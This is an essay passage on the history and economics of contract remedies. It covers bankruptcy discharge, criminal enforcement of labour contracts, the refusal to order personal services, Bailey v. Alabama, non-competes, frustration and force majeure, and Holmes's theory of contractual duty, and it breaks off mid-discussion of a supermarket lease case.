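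Critics reply that a discharge nobody can waive makes credit more expensive for everyone. Suppose a lender makes 100 loans of $1,000, and three borrowers go bankrupt and repay nothing. To break even, leaving aside its other costs, the lender must charge the other 97 about 3.1 per cent. If waivers made one of the three pay in full, it would need to charge only about 2 per cent. A borrower who is certain she will never file for bankruptcy pays the higher rate for insurance she does not want, and some critics would let her waive the discharge.

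I doubt the choice would stay voluntary for long. Once waivers were available, a borrower who refused one would look like somebody who expected to go bankrupt, and lenders would charge her more. Careful borrowers would sign to avoid that suspicion, even if they wanted the insurance. The same pressure leads an unknown workshop to offer 400 for a loss of 150. Unlike his argument about impulse, Jackson's argument about third parties also applies to careful borrowers.

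### What discharge costs other borrowers

Gross and colleagues used the 2005 reform to measure how bankruptcy law affects interest rates. They estimate that the reform cut bankruptcy filings by about half. The drop varied with borrowers' credit scores, so they compared credit card offers across score bands before and after the law took effect. For each percentage point fall in a band's filing risk, its interest rate fell by 0.7 to 0.9 of a percentage point, which would save a borrower $35 to $45 a year on a constant $5,000 balance. Lenders therefore passed on a good part of their gain to borrowers, which opponents of the reform had doubted they would do. The method assumes that rates in the different bands would otherwise have moved together, and Gross and colleagues found no sign of diverging trends in the years before the reform.

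The same study found that borrowers lost some of the protection bankruptcy had given them. Before the reform, an uninsured hospital stay raised a patient's chance of filing for bankruptcy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with only 0.4 afterwards. Congress had aimed at high earners who abused the system, but the income profile of filers did not change. The study inferred income from the median in each filer's ZIP code, which could hide some change. Still, the drop in filings after hospital stays is hard to explain as the end of abuse by high earners.

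### What happens to debtors

Comparing people who receive a discharge with people who don't would be misleading, because the second group may have been in worse trouble to begin with. Dobbie and Song avoided this problem by relying on the fact that many American bankruptcy courts assign cases to judges at random, and some judges dismiss many more Chapter 13 cases than others. Similar debtors can therefore get different results depending on their judge. The researchers linked the filings of 490,216 people to tax and death records, and some of those filings to property records.

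For debtors whose outcome depended on the judge, Chapter 13 protection raised average earnings over the next five years by $5,562 a year, or about 25 per cent of what filers had earned before. It reduced the share who died within five years by 1.2 percentage points and the share who lost their homes to foreclosure by 19.1 points. The earnings gap arose mostly because the earnings of debtors whose cases were dismissed fell and stayed low, while protected debtors earned about what they had before. The gap was larger where state law let creditors take more of a worker's pay, which fits Justice Sutherland's remark about earning wholly for a creditor. Protected debtors were also more likely to stay in the same job and the same state.

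Dobbie, Goldsmith-Pinkham and Yang (2015) used the same design with credit records in *Consumer Bankruptcy and Financial Health*. Bankruptcy protection raised the chance of owning a home by 13.2 percentage points and cut debt in collection by $1,315.

These results come from Chapter 13, which accounts for about a quarter of filings. Nearly everyone who files under Chapter 7 succeeds, so Dobbie and Song compared those filers before and after their cases, without random assignment. They found a gain in earnings of $1,639 to $1,936 a year and no effect on deaths. Both designs start on the day of filing, so they can measure what relief does for people already in trouble, but not whether the prospect of relief led some of them to borrow too much.

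The prospect of a discharge may also matter to people who start businesses. *Bankruptcy and Entrepreneurship* models a firm that depends on its owner and a bank that has lent to it. If the firm fails, the owner will work hard at a new start only if he keeps enough of the gains. The bank bears the full cost of forgiving his debt but collects only part of the benefit, so it forgives too little. A legal fresh start forces it to forgive more, which increases the total gain to society in the model. The argument applies to a bank that already knows its borrower, and we cannot learn from a model how many more people would start firms if they expected a discharge.

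## From 1823: promises to work that courts will not compel

A discharge protects a debtor's future wages from her old creditors. The law took longer to protect people who had promised the work itself. Until 1875, a worker in Britain who quit before his contract ran out committed a crime.

### Prison for leaving work

Under the Master and Servant Act of 1823, a magistrate could send a worker who left early to up to three months' hard labour. He could also dock the worker's wages or end the contract. An employer who broke the contract, say by not paying, faced only an order to pay. Naidu and Yuchtman, in *Web Appendix to "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, trace this approach to the medieval Statute of Labourers and the sixteenth-century Statute of Artificers, which applied most clearly to farm work. As industry grew, it was unclear whether those laws covered the new trades, so Parliament passed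 a series of Acts to extend them.

Magistrates in England and Wales heard about 10,000 criminal cases a year over breaches of labour contracts between 1858 and 1875. Parliament made fines the usual punishment in 1867. In 1875 it made these breaches a civil matter, with exceptions such as walkouts that endangered life or cut off a town's gas or water.

The threat of prison was harsh, but it could make a worker's promise to stay credible. Suppose a spinner can earn 26 shillings a week at any mill in a boom and 14 in a slump, the two are equally likely, and he would prefer a steady 19. A mill that pays him 19 throughout gains 7 shillings a week in a boom and loses 5 in a slump, so it profits on average if he stays. If he can leave whenever a rival offers 26, the mill bears the losses without the gains, so it will not offer the steady wage.

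In *Coercive contract enforcement*, Naidu and Yuchtman (2013) built a model in which some workers break their contracts and some employers prosecute, and tested it on British records. To identify changes in labour demand that local courts had not caused, they used changes in the prices of textiles, iron and coal. When the price of iron rose, employers in iron districts wanted more workers, while districts without ironworks felt little change. Prosecutions rose where the local industry was booming, which is when workers had most to gain by leaving. After Parliament abolished the criminal penalty, wages in counties that had seen more prosecutions rose more and varied more with booms and slumps.

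One would expect this pattern if workers had been accepting lower pay in exchange for steadier pay. One would also expect roughly the same pattern if the law had simply weakened their bargaining position, since workers who cannot leave during a boom cannot bargain for the higher wages it would bring. The comparison between counties also can't show how much wages rose nationally.

The first finding is also less secure than it looked. In *Robustness Report on "Coercive Contract Enforcement"*, Campbell, Brodeur and colleagues (2024) reproduced all the regression tables, but the results held in only half of their checks with varied methods. The results were sensitive to comparing labour prosecutions with other prosecutions, which matters because a boom that fills a town with new people may raise prosecutions of every kind. They were also sensitive to allowing each region its own changes from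 year to year.

### The singer and the dancers

Civil courts had meanwhile settled on a different rule, awarding damages against someone who broke a promise to work but refusing to order her to do the work. *The Case for Specific Performance of Personal Service Contracts* (Krawiec and Oman, 2025) traces the rule to English equity judges of the early nineteenth century, who worried mainly about supervision. American courts followed them. In *Sanquirico v. Benedetti* (1847), a New York Supreme Court case about a singer, the judge allowed that equity might order personal services in some cases but refused to do so in this one because he saw no practical way to compel the performance. English and American judges began to talk about slavery and freedom only later in the century, when the rule was well established.

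The best-known case also involved a singer, Johanna Wagner. In November 1851 she agreed to sing for three months at Her Majesty's Theatre in London, which Benjamin Lumley ran, and not to sing anywhere else during that time. According to e-lawresources' *Lumley v Wagner*, Frederick Gye of the rival theatre at Covent Garden then offered her more money. The Spectator reported in April 1852 that Lumley had asked the court to restrain Wagner from singing for anyone else, her father from permitting it, and Gye from accepting her services.

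Lumley won. The Lord Chancellor, Lord St Leonards, said that he could not make Wagner sing but could hold her to her promise not to sing elsewhere, using an order that lawyers call a negative injunction. He conceded that the order might push her towards keeping the rest of the bargain, but added, "I disclaim doing indirectly what I cannot do directly." Wagner did not sing for either manager that season.

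The next generation of judges was uneasy about this. In *De Francesco v Barnum* (1890), a fourteen-year-old girl had signed on for seven years as an apprentice stage dancer. She could not marry, or dance for anyone else without her master's consent. The master did not have to find her any engagements, and paid her only for those he found. When the circus owner P. T. Barnum hired some of his apprentices, the master sued. Lord Justice Fry held that the deed was too one-sided to bind a child. He also said courts should be careful "lest they should turn contracts of service into contracts of slavery". He objected to forcing people to continue a personal relationship that one of them no longer wanted. In 1891 the Court of Appeal called the Wagner decision an anomaly that judges should not extend.

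A negative injunction, which forbids a promisor to work for others, compels more when the promisor has few other ways to make a living. In Illinois in 1900, Judge Dunne saw no difference between ordering a man to work for one employer and forbidding him to work for others. For a man without means, he wrote, "Work for me or nobody" meant "Work for me or starve." Under the Restatement, which now takes the same view, a court should not grant the injunction if it would probably force the employee back into a personal relationship or leave her with no other reasonable way to make a living.

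In 1936 an English judge barred Bette Davis from making films for anyone except Warner Brothers, reasoning that she could support herself in some other way, and she went back to the studio. In 1964 Paramount obtained a similar order against her in California, but a higher court reversed it because its purpose was to coerce her into working.

The objection is much weaker between companies. In 2005, in one of the later cases listed under *Lumley v Wagner*, the English Court of Appeal upheld an injunction that barred a shipowner from using its vessels inconsistently with a charter, even though the owner's only realistic option was to perform the charter.

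### Debt and forced labour in the American South

The Thirteenth Amendment to the US Constitution, ratified in 1865, abolished slavery and "involuntary servitude" except as punishment for crime. Southern states then used the exception by treating labourers as guilty of fraud if they took a planter's advance of a few dollars against a year's work and left without repaying it.

Lonzo Bailey, a Black farmhand in Alabama, took a $15 advance on a one-year contract at $12 a month and left after a little over a month. Alabama's statute nominally punished only people who had intended to cheat from the start, but a 1903 amendment made failure to work or repay, without just cause, sufficient evidence of that intent. According to the opinion on FindLaw, a state rule of evidence also barred defendants from testifying about any motive they had not told anyone at the time, so Bailey couldn't tell the jury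 that he had meant to do the work. The court fined him $30, and since he could not pay the fine or the costs, he faced 136 days of hard labour.

In *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911), the U.S. Supreme Court judged the statute by what it did rather than by its label. If the statute's natural and inevitable purpose was to punish people for not performing labour contracts, it compelled labour and violated the Thirteenth Amendment. The vote was seven to two, according to the Encyclopedia of Alabama's article on the case.

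Justice Holmes's dissent is harder to answer than the result suggests. Everyone accepted that Bailey could owe damages for leaving, and the threat of damages also gives a labourer a reason to stay. Holmes could not see why a legal duty became servitude when the state added a stronger reason of the same kind, the threat of prison. The majority answered that a man who owes money can still choose to leave and owe it, while a man who faces prison is made to work. This distinction by type of sanction works well at the extremes but less well in the middle, where a debt can be so large that the labourer has a choice in name only.

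Bailey had signed freely, but Justice Hughes wrote for the Court that employers could easily defeat the Amendment if an advance and a signature were enough to hold a debtor to compulsory service. Workers therefore cannot waive the protection by contract.

Florida kept a similar law for another three decades. James Pollock received a $5 advance, did not do the work, pleaded guilty, and went to jail because he could not pay a $100 fine. The State argued that his plea made the presumption of fraud irrelevant. In *Pollock v. Williams* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed, because a labourer who knows he will be convicted under the presumption has little reason to fight the charge. It struck down the whole statute. Justice Jackson wrote that a worker's defence against long hours, low pay and bad treatment is "the right to change employers", a reason that does not depend on the history of slavery.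 If a worker cannot quit, his employer has no incentive to treat him decently, and other workers have to compete with someone who will accept bad terms.

### Should a court ever order someone to work?

Neither decision concerned an ordinary civil order, and the Supreme Court has never directly decided whether one would violate the Amendment. Krawiec and Oman argue that such an order need not violate it, and that the complete ban on these orders is a mistake. Most American employees can leave whenever they like without breaking a contract, so the question mainly concerns chief executives, athletes and entertainers on fixed-term contracts, who are well paid and have lawyers.

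Money damages and negative injunctions also work worst against these people. The basketball player Rick Barry signed with Oakland for the 1967–68 season while he was under contract to the San Francisco Warriors. A court barred him from playing for Oakland, so he sat out the season. The trial court found that the Warriors took $346,000 at the gate without him and would have taken about $750,000 with him, but it awarded no damages. Krawiec and Oman also point to the film studio Lionsgate, which cast Jennifer Lawrence in *The Hunger Games* when many young actresses could have played the part. After the first film it could not replace her, and nobody could have said in advance what losing her would cost. An employer who fears this kind of hold-up will invest less in the people it hires.

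They propose four conditions. Damages must be inadequate, the parties must have explicitly agreed to the remedy in writing, their bargaining power must be roughly equal, and no order may last more than one year. A lawyer or agent on the employee's side is good evidence of roughly equal bargaining power. The written agreement is necessary but would not bind the judge.

The constitutional argument relies on what "involuntary servitude" meant before 1865. Several northern states had already banned it, and slaveholders who moved there tried to keep their workers by contract. Courts and state constitutions responded with four conditions: the worker had to be free when he signed, the employer could not use violence or dominate him, the term had to be short, and the pay had to be fair. A film star's contract meets all four. But in the 1821 Indiana case that Krawiec and Oman cite on violence, the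 state's supreme court freed Mary Clark, a Black woman who had signed a twenty-year indenture, because she no longer wished to serve. That reasoning is awkward for their argument, because it treats her service as involuntary once she was unwilling to perform it, whatever she had agreed at signing.

The other objections concern supervision and liberty. A judge can see whether a singer turned up, but can't easily tell whether she sang badly on purpose or because she had a sore throat. Krawiec and Oman reply that collecting damages is expensive too, since a court may have to trace and seize assets that are easy to hide. They also expect most orders to end in a deal where the employee pays to leave. On liberty, they give the example of a musician who has promised one very valuable concert. Making her work for an evening may restrict her life far less than a ruinous damages award.

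The concert is their best example, because the work is short and the alternative is severe. It does not carry over well to a year in an office or on a team, where the employee must take daily instructions from someone she is trying to leave. A promisor who cannot pay damages can also usually discharge the debt in bankruptcy, but she cannot escape an order to work that way. If she disobeys the order, a judge can fine or imprison her for contempt. A deal struck under that threat may be efficient, but the employee is paying for permission to quit, and the sanction behind the deal is the one that Parliament abandoned in 1875. For anyone who accepts the majority's line in *Bailey*, this is a strong reason to keep the ban for continuing employment, though Holmes would have said that it proves nothing, because all remedies are threats.

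Krawiec and Oman cite the armed forces as support for their claim about investment, since the armed forces can jail deserters and pay for a great deal of training, including graduate degrees. The comparison is weak evidence because governments train soldiers for reasons unrelated to recouping the cost, and recruits have no private market in which to buy basic combat training.

For now, the parties cannot choose the remedy in advance. In Britain, a 1992 statute forbids courts to compel an employee to work, whether by specific performance or by injunction. California's Civil Code also rules out specific enforcement of a duty to perform personal services.

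### Contracts that make leaving expensive

Since courts won't order employees to work, employers look for other ways to keep them. California limits the simplest one, a very long contract. Under section 2855 of its Labor Code, nobody can enforce a personal service contract against an employee more than seven years after the service began. This is broader than the rule against compelled work, because after seven years the employer can't get damages either.

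Warner Brothers suspended the actress Olivia de Havilland for refusing roles and added the suspended weeks to the end of her seven-year contract. In 1944 a California appeal court held that the cap meant seven calendar years, and that an employee could not sign it away because it existed for the public's benefit. The cap is still in force, with one large exception. Since 1987 a record company has been able to claim damages from an artist who invokes the cap before delivering all the albums they promised.

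A non-compete clause leaves an employee free to quit but bars her from joining or starting a rival for some period afterwards. It resembles a negative injunction, except that the employer writes the terms, and it can bind people with far less money than Johanna Wagner. Most American states enforce such clauses if they are reasonable in length and area. California has treated them as void since 1872, and Minnesota bans those signed since July 2023. Florida moved the other way in 2025 and now allows restrictions of up to four years on certain higher-paid employees.

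In April 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US competition and consumer protection agency, issued a rule banning nearly all non-competes for workers. The agency estimated that non-competes bound about 30 million people. A federal court in Texas set the rule aside in August 2024, shortly before it was due to take effect, holding that the FTC had no power to make it. The FTC dropped its appeal in September 2025. There is therefore no federal ban, and whether a non-compete is enforceable depends on state law.

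Krawiec and Oman see non-competes as a poor substitute for enforceable fixed-term contracts, and think employers would need fewer of them if courts would order performance. That may be true of film studios, but it is doubtful for the fast-food chains they also mention. The chains could already offer a two-year contract and claim damages from anyone who left early. They prefer jobs that either side can end at any time, combined with a non-compete, because this restricts the worker without committing the employer to keep her.

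Other employers charge workers for leaving. A hospital might train a new nurse and require her to repay $10,000 if she quits within two years. She can leave at any time, but if she has no savings she may feel no freer than Judge Dunne's man without means. Courts can sometimes strike down such a charge as a penalty clause, but she would have to refuse to pay and risk a lawsuit to find out whether hers is enforceable.

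California's Assembly Bill 692 removes that risk for contracts signed on or after 1 January 2026. An employer may not require a worker to pay a fee or repay a debt because the job has ended. A worker can sue for her actual loss or $5,000, whichever is greater. The statute exempts some arrangements, including approved apprenticeships. An employer may also reclaim a signing bonus if the worker resigns or commits misconduct, but the terms must be in a separate agreement, and she must have five business days to consult a lawyer. The amount she owes must shrink as she serves and carry no interest, and the obligation must end within two years. She must also be able to take the bonus at the end of that period instead.

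Under the exception for tuition, an employer may still seek repayment of the cost of a transferable credential that the job did not require, on conditions much like those for bonuses. Economists since Gary Becker have distinguished general training, which raises a worker's pay anywhere, from specific training, which is useful only at one firm. An employer has little reason to pay for general training if the worker can take it straight to a competitor, so a ban on repayment could end some of it. This risk is smaller for specific training, because other firms will not pay extra for it. California has roughly followed this distinction, but employers who give general training on the job without a credential can no longer recover its cost from a worker who leaves.

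## From 1863: impossibility, frustration and force majeure

A landowner named Paradine sued his tenant, Jane, for three years' rent on land that Prince Rupert's army had occupied during the English Civil War. The army had driven Jane out and he had earned nothing from the land, but in *Paradine v. Jane* (1647) the King's Bench held him to the lease. The judges said that the law excuses a person from a duty it imposes if an enemy or a storm makes the duty impossible to perform, but that a person who takes on a duty by contract must perform it whatever happens, "because he might have provided against it by his contract". They added that because a tenant keeps any chance profits, he must also bear chance losses.

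### The burnt hall and the cancelled procession

Courts did excuse promises of personal work when the promisor died. If an author died before finishing a book, his publisher could not sue the executors, even if the contract made no exception for death. In *Taylor v Caldwell* (1863), the Queen's Bench extended this excuse to contracts that depended on the continued existence of a particular thing. Concert promoters had hired the Surrey Gardens and Music Hall for four days in the summer of 1861, at £100 a day. The hall burned down before the first concert through nobody's fault, and the promoters sued for what they had spent on advertising and preparation.

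Mr Justice Blackburn kept the rule that a promisor must perform or pay damages, even if an accident makes performance impossible. But he held that it did not apply where both sides must have known that the contract depended on a particular thing continuing to exist. Such a contract contained an implied condition that excused both sides if the thing perished. The promoters therefore owed no rent and the owners did not have to provide the hall, but the promoters bore their own wasted costs. Blackburn thought most people would have agreed to the condition if somebody had raised the matter.

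In the Court of Appeal case *Krell v. Henry* (1903), Henry had agreed to pay £75 to use a flat in Pall Mall during the day on 26 and 27 June 1902, when Edward VII's coronation processions were due to pass the windows. He paid £25 at once. The King fell ill, the processions did not take place, and Henry refused to pay the other £50. The flat was intact, and he could still have used it on both days. The letters that made up the contract did not mention the coronation.

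Lord Justice Vaughan Williams asked what the foundation of the contract was, whether the event had prevented its performance, and whether the parties could reasonably have had that event in mind. He held that the foundation was the view of the procession, because a notice at the flat had advertised its windows for that purpose. He contrasted this with a passenger who hires a cab at a high price to go to Epsom on Derby Day. If there is no race, the passenger still owes the fare, because any cab would have done and the race was only his own reason for going. Lord Justice Romer agreed with some doubt, since Henry might have taken on the risk of a cancellation. That doubt is hard to dismiss, because people who pay to watch a public event know it might be cancelled.

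Henry dropped his claim for the £25 deposit. Under the Law Reform (Frustrated Contracts) Act 1943, he would now get it back, less whatever the court let Krell keep for expenses.

### Why the excuse stayed narrow

English lawyers call this excuse frustration, the ending of a contract by law because later events have made performance impossible or radically different. The modern definition comes from the House of Lords' decision in *Davis Contractors Ltd v Fareham Urban District Council* (1956). In 1946 a firm of builders agreed to put up 78 houses in eight months at a fixed price. Skilled workers were scarce after the war, and the job took 22 months. The council paid £94,424, but the work had cost the builders £115,233. They argued that the contract had ended and that the council owed them a reasonable price instead. An arbitrator agreed and would have given them another £17,258, but the House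 of Lords gave them nothing more.

Lord Radcliffe said that frustration requires an event, without either side's fault, that would make performance "radically different from that which was undertaken by the contract". Hardship and financial loss are not enough. He was also sceptical of Blackburn's implied condition, because people can hardly have provided, even silently, for something they did not foresee. He thought the court applies a rule of its own. The builders failed because everybody in 1946 could see that labour might run short. The letter with their original offer had made it "subject to adequate supplies" of labour, but the final contract did not include that letter. He said builders should put explicit conditions into their fixed-price contracts, which is much what the judges had told Jane. A promisor usually bears the loss if the contract omits the contingency.

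The Suez Canal was closed from November 1956 to April 1957, and ships had to sail round the Cape of Good Hope. American and English courts were asked to decide whether the longer voyage excused performance. *An Economic Perspective on Contractual Excuse* (Johnston, 2025) reports that in the American case *Transatlantic Financing*, the detour added $43,972 to a voyage priced at $305,842.92. A federal appeals court thought this increase of about 14 per cent too small to excuse performance, and the closure foreseeable once Egypt had nationalised the canal. In England, a judge released a shipowner from its contract in 1960. But in 1961 the House of Lords held that a seller of Sudanese groundnuts had been bound to ship them to Hamburg by the longer route, and in 1964 the Court of Appeal overruled the 1960 decision.

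English courts still apply Lord Radcliffe's test. They now weigh several factors, including the contract's terms, what the parties knew and expected, and whether performance remains possible. In 2019 the High Court held the European Medicines Agency to a 25-year lease in London, although Brexit had forced it to move to Amsterdam.

American law has a looser test on paper. In 1916 California's highest court released builders from a promise to take all their gravel from one landowner, because what remained lay under water and would have cost ten or twelve times as much to extract. The court treated work as legally impossible if its cost would be extreme and unreasonable. The Restatement and the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute for sales that nearly every state has adopted, both use this idea of impracticability. Courts usually require that an event made performance impracticable, that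 the parties had assumed it would not happen, and that the party seeking relief neither caused it nor took on the risk (Camero 2015, *Mission Impracticable*). A separate American doctrine of frustration covers cases like Henry's.

In practice American courts rarely excuse anyone, and New York's are especially strict. In the leading case, Kel Kim had rented an empty supermarket as a roller-skating rink and promised to carry $1 million of liability insurance. When the insurance market tightened in the mid-1980s, the company could find no more than $500,000. In 1987 New York's highest court held that it was in breach. The court would excuse a party only if an event that nobody could have foreseen or guarded against in the contract had destroyed the subject of the contract or the means of performance. Johnston found 195 later New York cases that cite or discuss this decision, and only one granted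 an excuse, to someone who would otherwise have violated a court order. The count probably makes the courts look a little stricter than they are, since a case may cite the decision without ruling on the point, and a promisee facing a strong excuse may never sue.

### Judges who may rewrite the contract

Frustration ends a contract, and an English judge has no power to keep it going at a fairer price. Many other legal systems give judges that power.

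| Law | When it applies | What a court may do | May the parties exclude it in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| England | Performance becomes impossible or radically different | End the contract | Yes, by providing for the event |
| Germany, Civil Code section 313 | Circumstances on which the contract rests change so seriously that one side cannot reasonably be held to it unaltered | Adapt the contract, or allow an exit if adaptation will not work | They may assign the risk to one side |
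| France, Civil Code article 1195 | An unforeseeable change makes performance excessively onerous | Revise or end the contract if renegotiation fails | Yes, a party may accept the risk |
| China, Civil Code article 533 | An unforeseeable change beyond ordinary commercial risk makes performance clearly unfair | Modify or end the contract if renegotiation fails | No, under a 2023 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court |

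German courts began adjusting contracts after the hyperinflation of the early 1920s, when a debtor could repay a loan in almost worthless marks, and the legislature put the doctrine into the Civil Code in 2002. In 1876 France's highest civil court refused to raise an irrigation fee set in 1567, although three centuries of inflation had left it far below the cost of maintaining the canal. A reform that took effect in October 2016 reversed that position, but the burdened party must keep performing while it tries to renegotiate. China's article came into force in 2021.

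American judges have occasionally tried the same thing. In 1980 a federal judge in Pennsylvania rewrote the price formula in a long-term contract under which the aluminium maker ALCOA stood to lose tens of millions of dollars, but few courts have followed him.

Adaptation avoids an all-or-nothing result. A judge with this power could have split the Fareham builders' loss of about £21,000 between them and the council. But the judge would have needed some idea of how the two sides would have shared the cost of a labour shortage if they had discussed it in 1946.

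### The party better able to bear the loss

Posner and Rosenfield (1977) argued in *Impossibility and Related Doctrines in Contract Law* that the loss should fall on the party that could have prevented the event, or insured against it, at the lower cost. *In Defense of the Impossibility Defense* quotes a passage in which they apply this rule to impossibility, frustration and impracticability, seeing no functional difference between them.

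Suppose a fire at the workshop building the machine would leave the buyer's factory idle at a cost of 200. The chance of a fire is 5 per cent, or 1 per cent if the workshop spends 4 on sprinklers. The sprinklers are worth buying because they cut the buyer's expected loss from 10 to 2, but only the workshop can install them. It will do so if the law makes it pay the buyer's 200 after a fire, but it has no reason to if the law excuses it and an insurer covers its own losses.

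Suppose instead that the danger is a flood that neither side can prevent, again with an expected loss of 10. An insurer would charge the workshop 15 to cover the buyer's loss, because it knows nothing about the buyer's factory. The buyer can add the risk to an existing policy for 11. If the contract puts the risk on the workshop, the price might be 115, and the workshop keeps 100 after insurance. If the parties move the risk to the buyer and cut the price to 102, the workshop keeps 102 and the buyer pays 113 in total, so both are 2 better off. Parties who thought about it would therefore excuse the workshop after a flood but not after a fire, and on this theory a court should do the same when the contract doesn't address the event.

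These figures are hard for a judge to reconstruct after the flood, when neither side has bought insurance and each has reason to exaggerate the other's opportunities. If the workshop could have found cover for 10.50, the answer would be reversed. Melvin Eisenberg, a leading American contracts scholar, doubted that courts could administer the rule at all, according to Shawn Bayern's 2019 review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss new scholarship. The rule is hard to apply to the Suez case, for example, because the shipowner knew more about routes and war risks, as the appeals court remarked, but its customer was the United States government, which could have absorbed $43,972 more easily than almost anyone.

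Benoliel (2020), in *The Impossibility Doctrine in Commercial Contracts*, tested the theory on 1,926 commercial contracts disclosed to the US securities regulator. If firms wanted losses to fall on the cheaper risk bearer, some should have written that rule into their contracts. Bayern reports that most left the traditional doctrine in place, and that none of the others used the theory's formula. This is evidence against having judges apply the rule, but weaker evidence about who firms want to bear a particular loss. A company could want the cheaper insurer to carry the flood risk and still not want to litigate who that is.

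Johnston says that no judicial opinion has applied the test. The nearest is probably one that Posner wrote as a federal judge in 1986, and even there he enforced the contract because its fixed price had already assigned the risk. Johnston would excuse almost nobody unless the contract does. A buyer who fixes a price of 100 today is protecting himself against having to pay 130 next year, and he would lose that protection just when he needed it if the seller could escape whenever costs jumped. A strict rule is also easy to contract around. A seller who wants an excuse has to ask for it and accept a lower price, and the buyer then knows not to rely too heavily on delivery.

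Camero replies that silence about a foreseeable risk does not show that the promisor accepted it. The parties may never have thought of it, may have run out of time, or may have failed to agree. This is a good objection to reading intentions into silence, but a weaker one to Johnston's argument, which concerns what later parties will do once they know the rule. His argument is strongest for companies with lawyers and weakest for people who will never learn the rule.

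*A New Theory of Impossibility, Impracticability, and Frustration* (2023) offers a different explanation, which focuses on what parties spend trying to escape contracts. A promisor facing ruin may spend heavily on escaping, and an excuse makes that spending unnecessary. But the prospect of an excuse can also encourage promisors to spend on proving that they deserve one.

### Writing the excuse into the contract

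Commercial parties usually follow Lord Radcliffe's advice and write a force majeure clause, which suspends or ends duties when certain outside events occur. The clause typically lists events such as war, strikes, floods and government orders, and then covers other causes beyond the parties' control. The event must have caused the failure to perform. The affected party must give notice, often within a few days, and must try to limit the effects. If the event lasts beyond a set period, such as ninety days, either side may end the contract.

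Any part of the clause can decide a case. New York courts read the closing phrase to cover only events of the same kind as those listed. Kel Kim had a clause with such a phrase, but the court held that failing to find insurance was not like a riot or a power cut. A company that had agreed to ship iron ore from Brazil to Malaysia lost on causation. A dam burst in 2015 and stopped production at the mine, but the English Court of Appeal held in 2019 that the clause did not excuse the company, because it would not have shipped the ore anyway.

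The duty to limit the effects reached the UK Supreme Court in *MUR Shipping BV v RTI Ltd* (2024). MUR had agreed to carry bauxite from Guinea to Ukraine for RTI, which was to pay in US dollars. In April 2018 the United States imposed sanctions on RTI's parent company. MUR expected the sanctions to delay dollar payments, declared force majeure and stopped nominating ships. The clause applied only if the affected party could not overcome the event by reasonable endeavours. RTI offered to pay in euros and cover the cost of converting them, which would have left MUR no worse off. The Supreme Court unanimously held that MUR could refuse, because reasonable endeavours meant trying to perform the contract as written, and the contract required dollars. The ruling makes such clauses more predictable, but it let MUR reject an offer that would have kept the bauxite moving.

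Covid led to many disputes over commercial rent. In 2020 the clothing company Gap stopped paying rent on two New York stores that lockdown orders had closed. Its lease counted emergency government controls as force majeure but reduced the rent only after physical damage, such as a fire. As Johnston explains, a court must therefore ask both whether the clause covers the event and whether it excuses the particular duty. Gap failed on the second question. The clause also weakened its claim to the general excuses, because it showed that the parties had foreseen government emergencies.

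Johnston thinks a force majeure clause should always replace the general excuses, since the parties have already bargained over how much relief to allow and what to charge for it. But under English law, a clause excludes frustration only for events it was meant to cover. In 1918 the House of Lords released a contractor from building a reservoir after the wartime government had ordered the work to stop, although the contract allowed extra time for delays from any cause.

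Some force majeure clauses did excuse parties during Covid. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York released the auction house Phillips from a promise to pay at least $5 million for a painting, under a clause covering circumstances beyond its reasonable control, which the court said included the pandemic. Also in 2022, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a shop closed by lockdown could seek a lower rent under section 313. It rejected a lower court's equal split of the rent and told judges to consider the shop's lost sales, state aid and insurance. English courts required commercial tenants to pay their rent, but Parliament then passed an Act in 2022 that let arbitrators reduce or postpone arrears from the closures.

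In April 2025 Reuters reported that the American aircraft-parts maker Howmet Aerospace had declared force majeure over President Trump's new tariffs and might stop shipping affected products. A tariff makes imports more expensive but doesn't forbid them, so a seller relying on the general American doctrine faces the same difficulty as the Suez shipowner. The seller's chances depend mainly on whether its force majeure clause mentions tariffs or increased costs.

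Parties to commercial contracts can usually waive these doctrines in advance. The American rules on impracticability do not help a seller who has agreed to bear the risk, and an English contractor can promise to perform or pay whatever happens. The main exception in both countries is illegality. During the First World War the House of Lords refused to enforce clauses that merely suspended contracts with German companies until peace, because nobody may agree to keep up a trading relationship with the enemy. China's ban on advance waivers is much broader and prevents even two large companies from agreeing that a price will stand whatever happens.

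## From 1897: damages instead of performance, and the theory of efficient breach

A seller whose costs have jumped seldom gets help from frustration, and his force majeure clause may not cover the event. He can still refuse to deliver, and a common-law court will then normally order him to pay damages rather than deliver the goods. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes, then a judge on the highest court of Massachusetts and later the dissenter in *Bailey*, defined contractual duty by this practice. He wrote that the duty to keep a contract is only "a prediction that you must pay damages if you do not keep it".

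He was talking to law students about how to study law. Anyone who wants to know the law and nothing else, he said, should look at it as a "bad man" would, someone with no conscience who still wants to avoid paying money or going to jail. Such a man sees no difference between a fine and a tax of the same amount. According to *Oliver Wendell Holmes's Theory of Contract Law at the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court*, he had been moving towards this view since 1872, when he wrote that for some contracts it was hard to say that there was strictly a duty at all.

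Holmes cited an early seventeenth-century case in support. A man had promised to grant a lease, and the other party sued to make him grant it. Chief Justice Coke stopped the suit because he thought such a promisor means to choose between granting the lease and paying for the loss. Holmes conceded that the courts of his own day would not go that far. He also conceded that his account did not fit cases in which a court of equity orders a party to act and imprisons him if he refuses, but he thought these cases too few to build a theory on.

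### When a court orders performance

English and American courts order specific performance only where damages would be inadequate. Land is the standard example. Courts treat every plot as unique, so the buyer of a house can usually insist on getting the house, as a buyer of unique goods can.

Even when damages are inadequate, a court may refuse to order performance because the order would be too troublesome to enforce. The leading English decision is *Co-operative Insurance Society Ltd v Argyll Stores (Holdings) Ltd*, which Estates Gazette prints in full. It concerned a Safeway supermarket in Sheffield, by far the largest of about 25 shops in the Hillsborough Shopping Centre. Argyll, which ran the supermarket, had a 35-year lease from 1979 and had promised to keep the premises open for retail trade during the usual hours. The shop lost about £70,000 in a year, and in April 1995 Argyll announced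 that the shop would close the following month. The landlord asked Argyll to stay until a new tenant could be found, and offered to discuss a temporary cut in the rent. Nobody replied, because Argyll had made the manager who received the letter redundant. The shop closed, and Argyll stripped out the fittings.

Argyll admitted the breach and agreed to pay damages, but the landlord wanted the shop open. The trial judge refused to order this, partly because refitting the shop would have cost over £1 million. The Court of Appeal ordered Argyll to trade until the lease ended in August 2014 or another tenant took over. A new tenant arrived before the order took effect. The dispute still went to the House of Lords in 1997, formally over legal costs, though the ruling would affect similar leases across the country.

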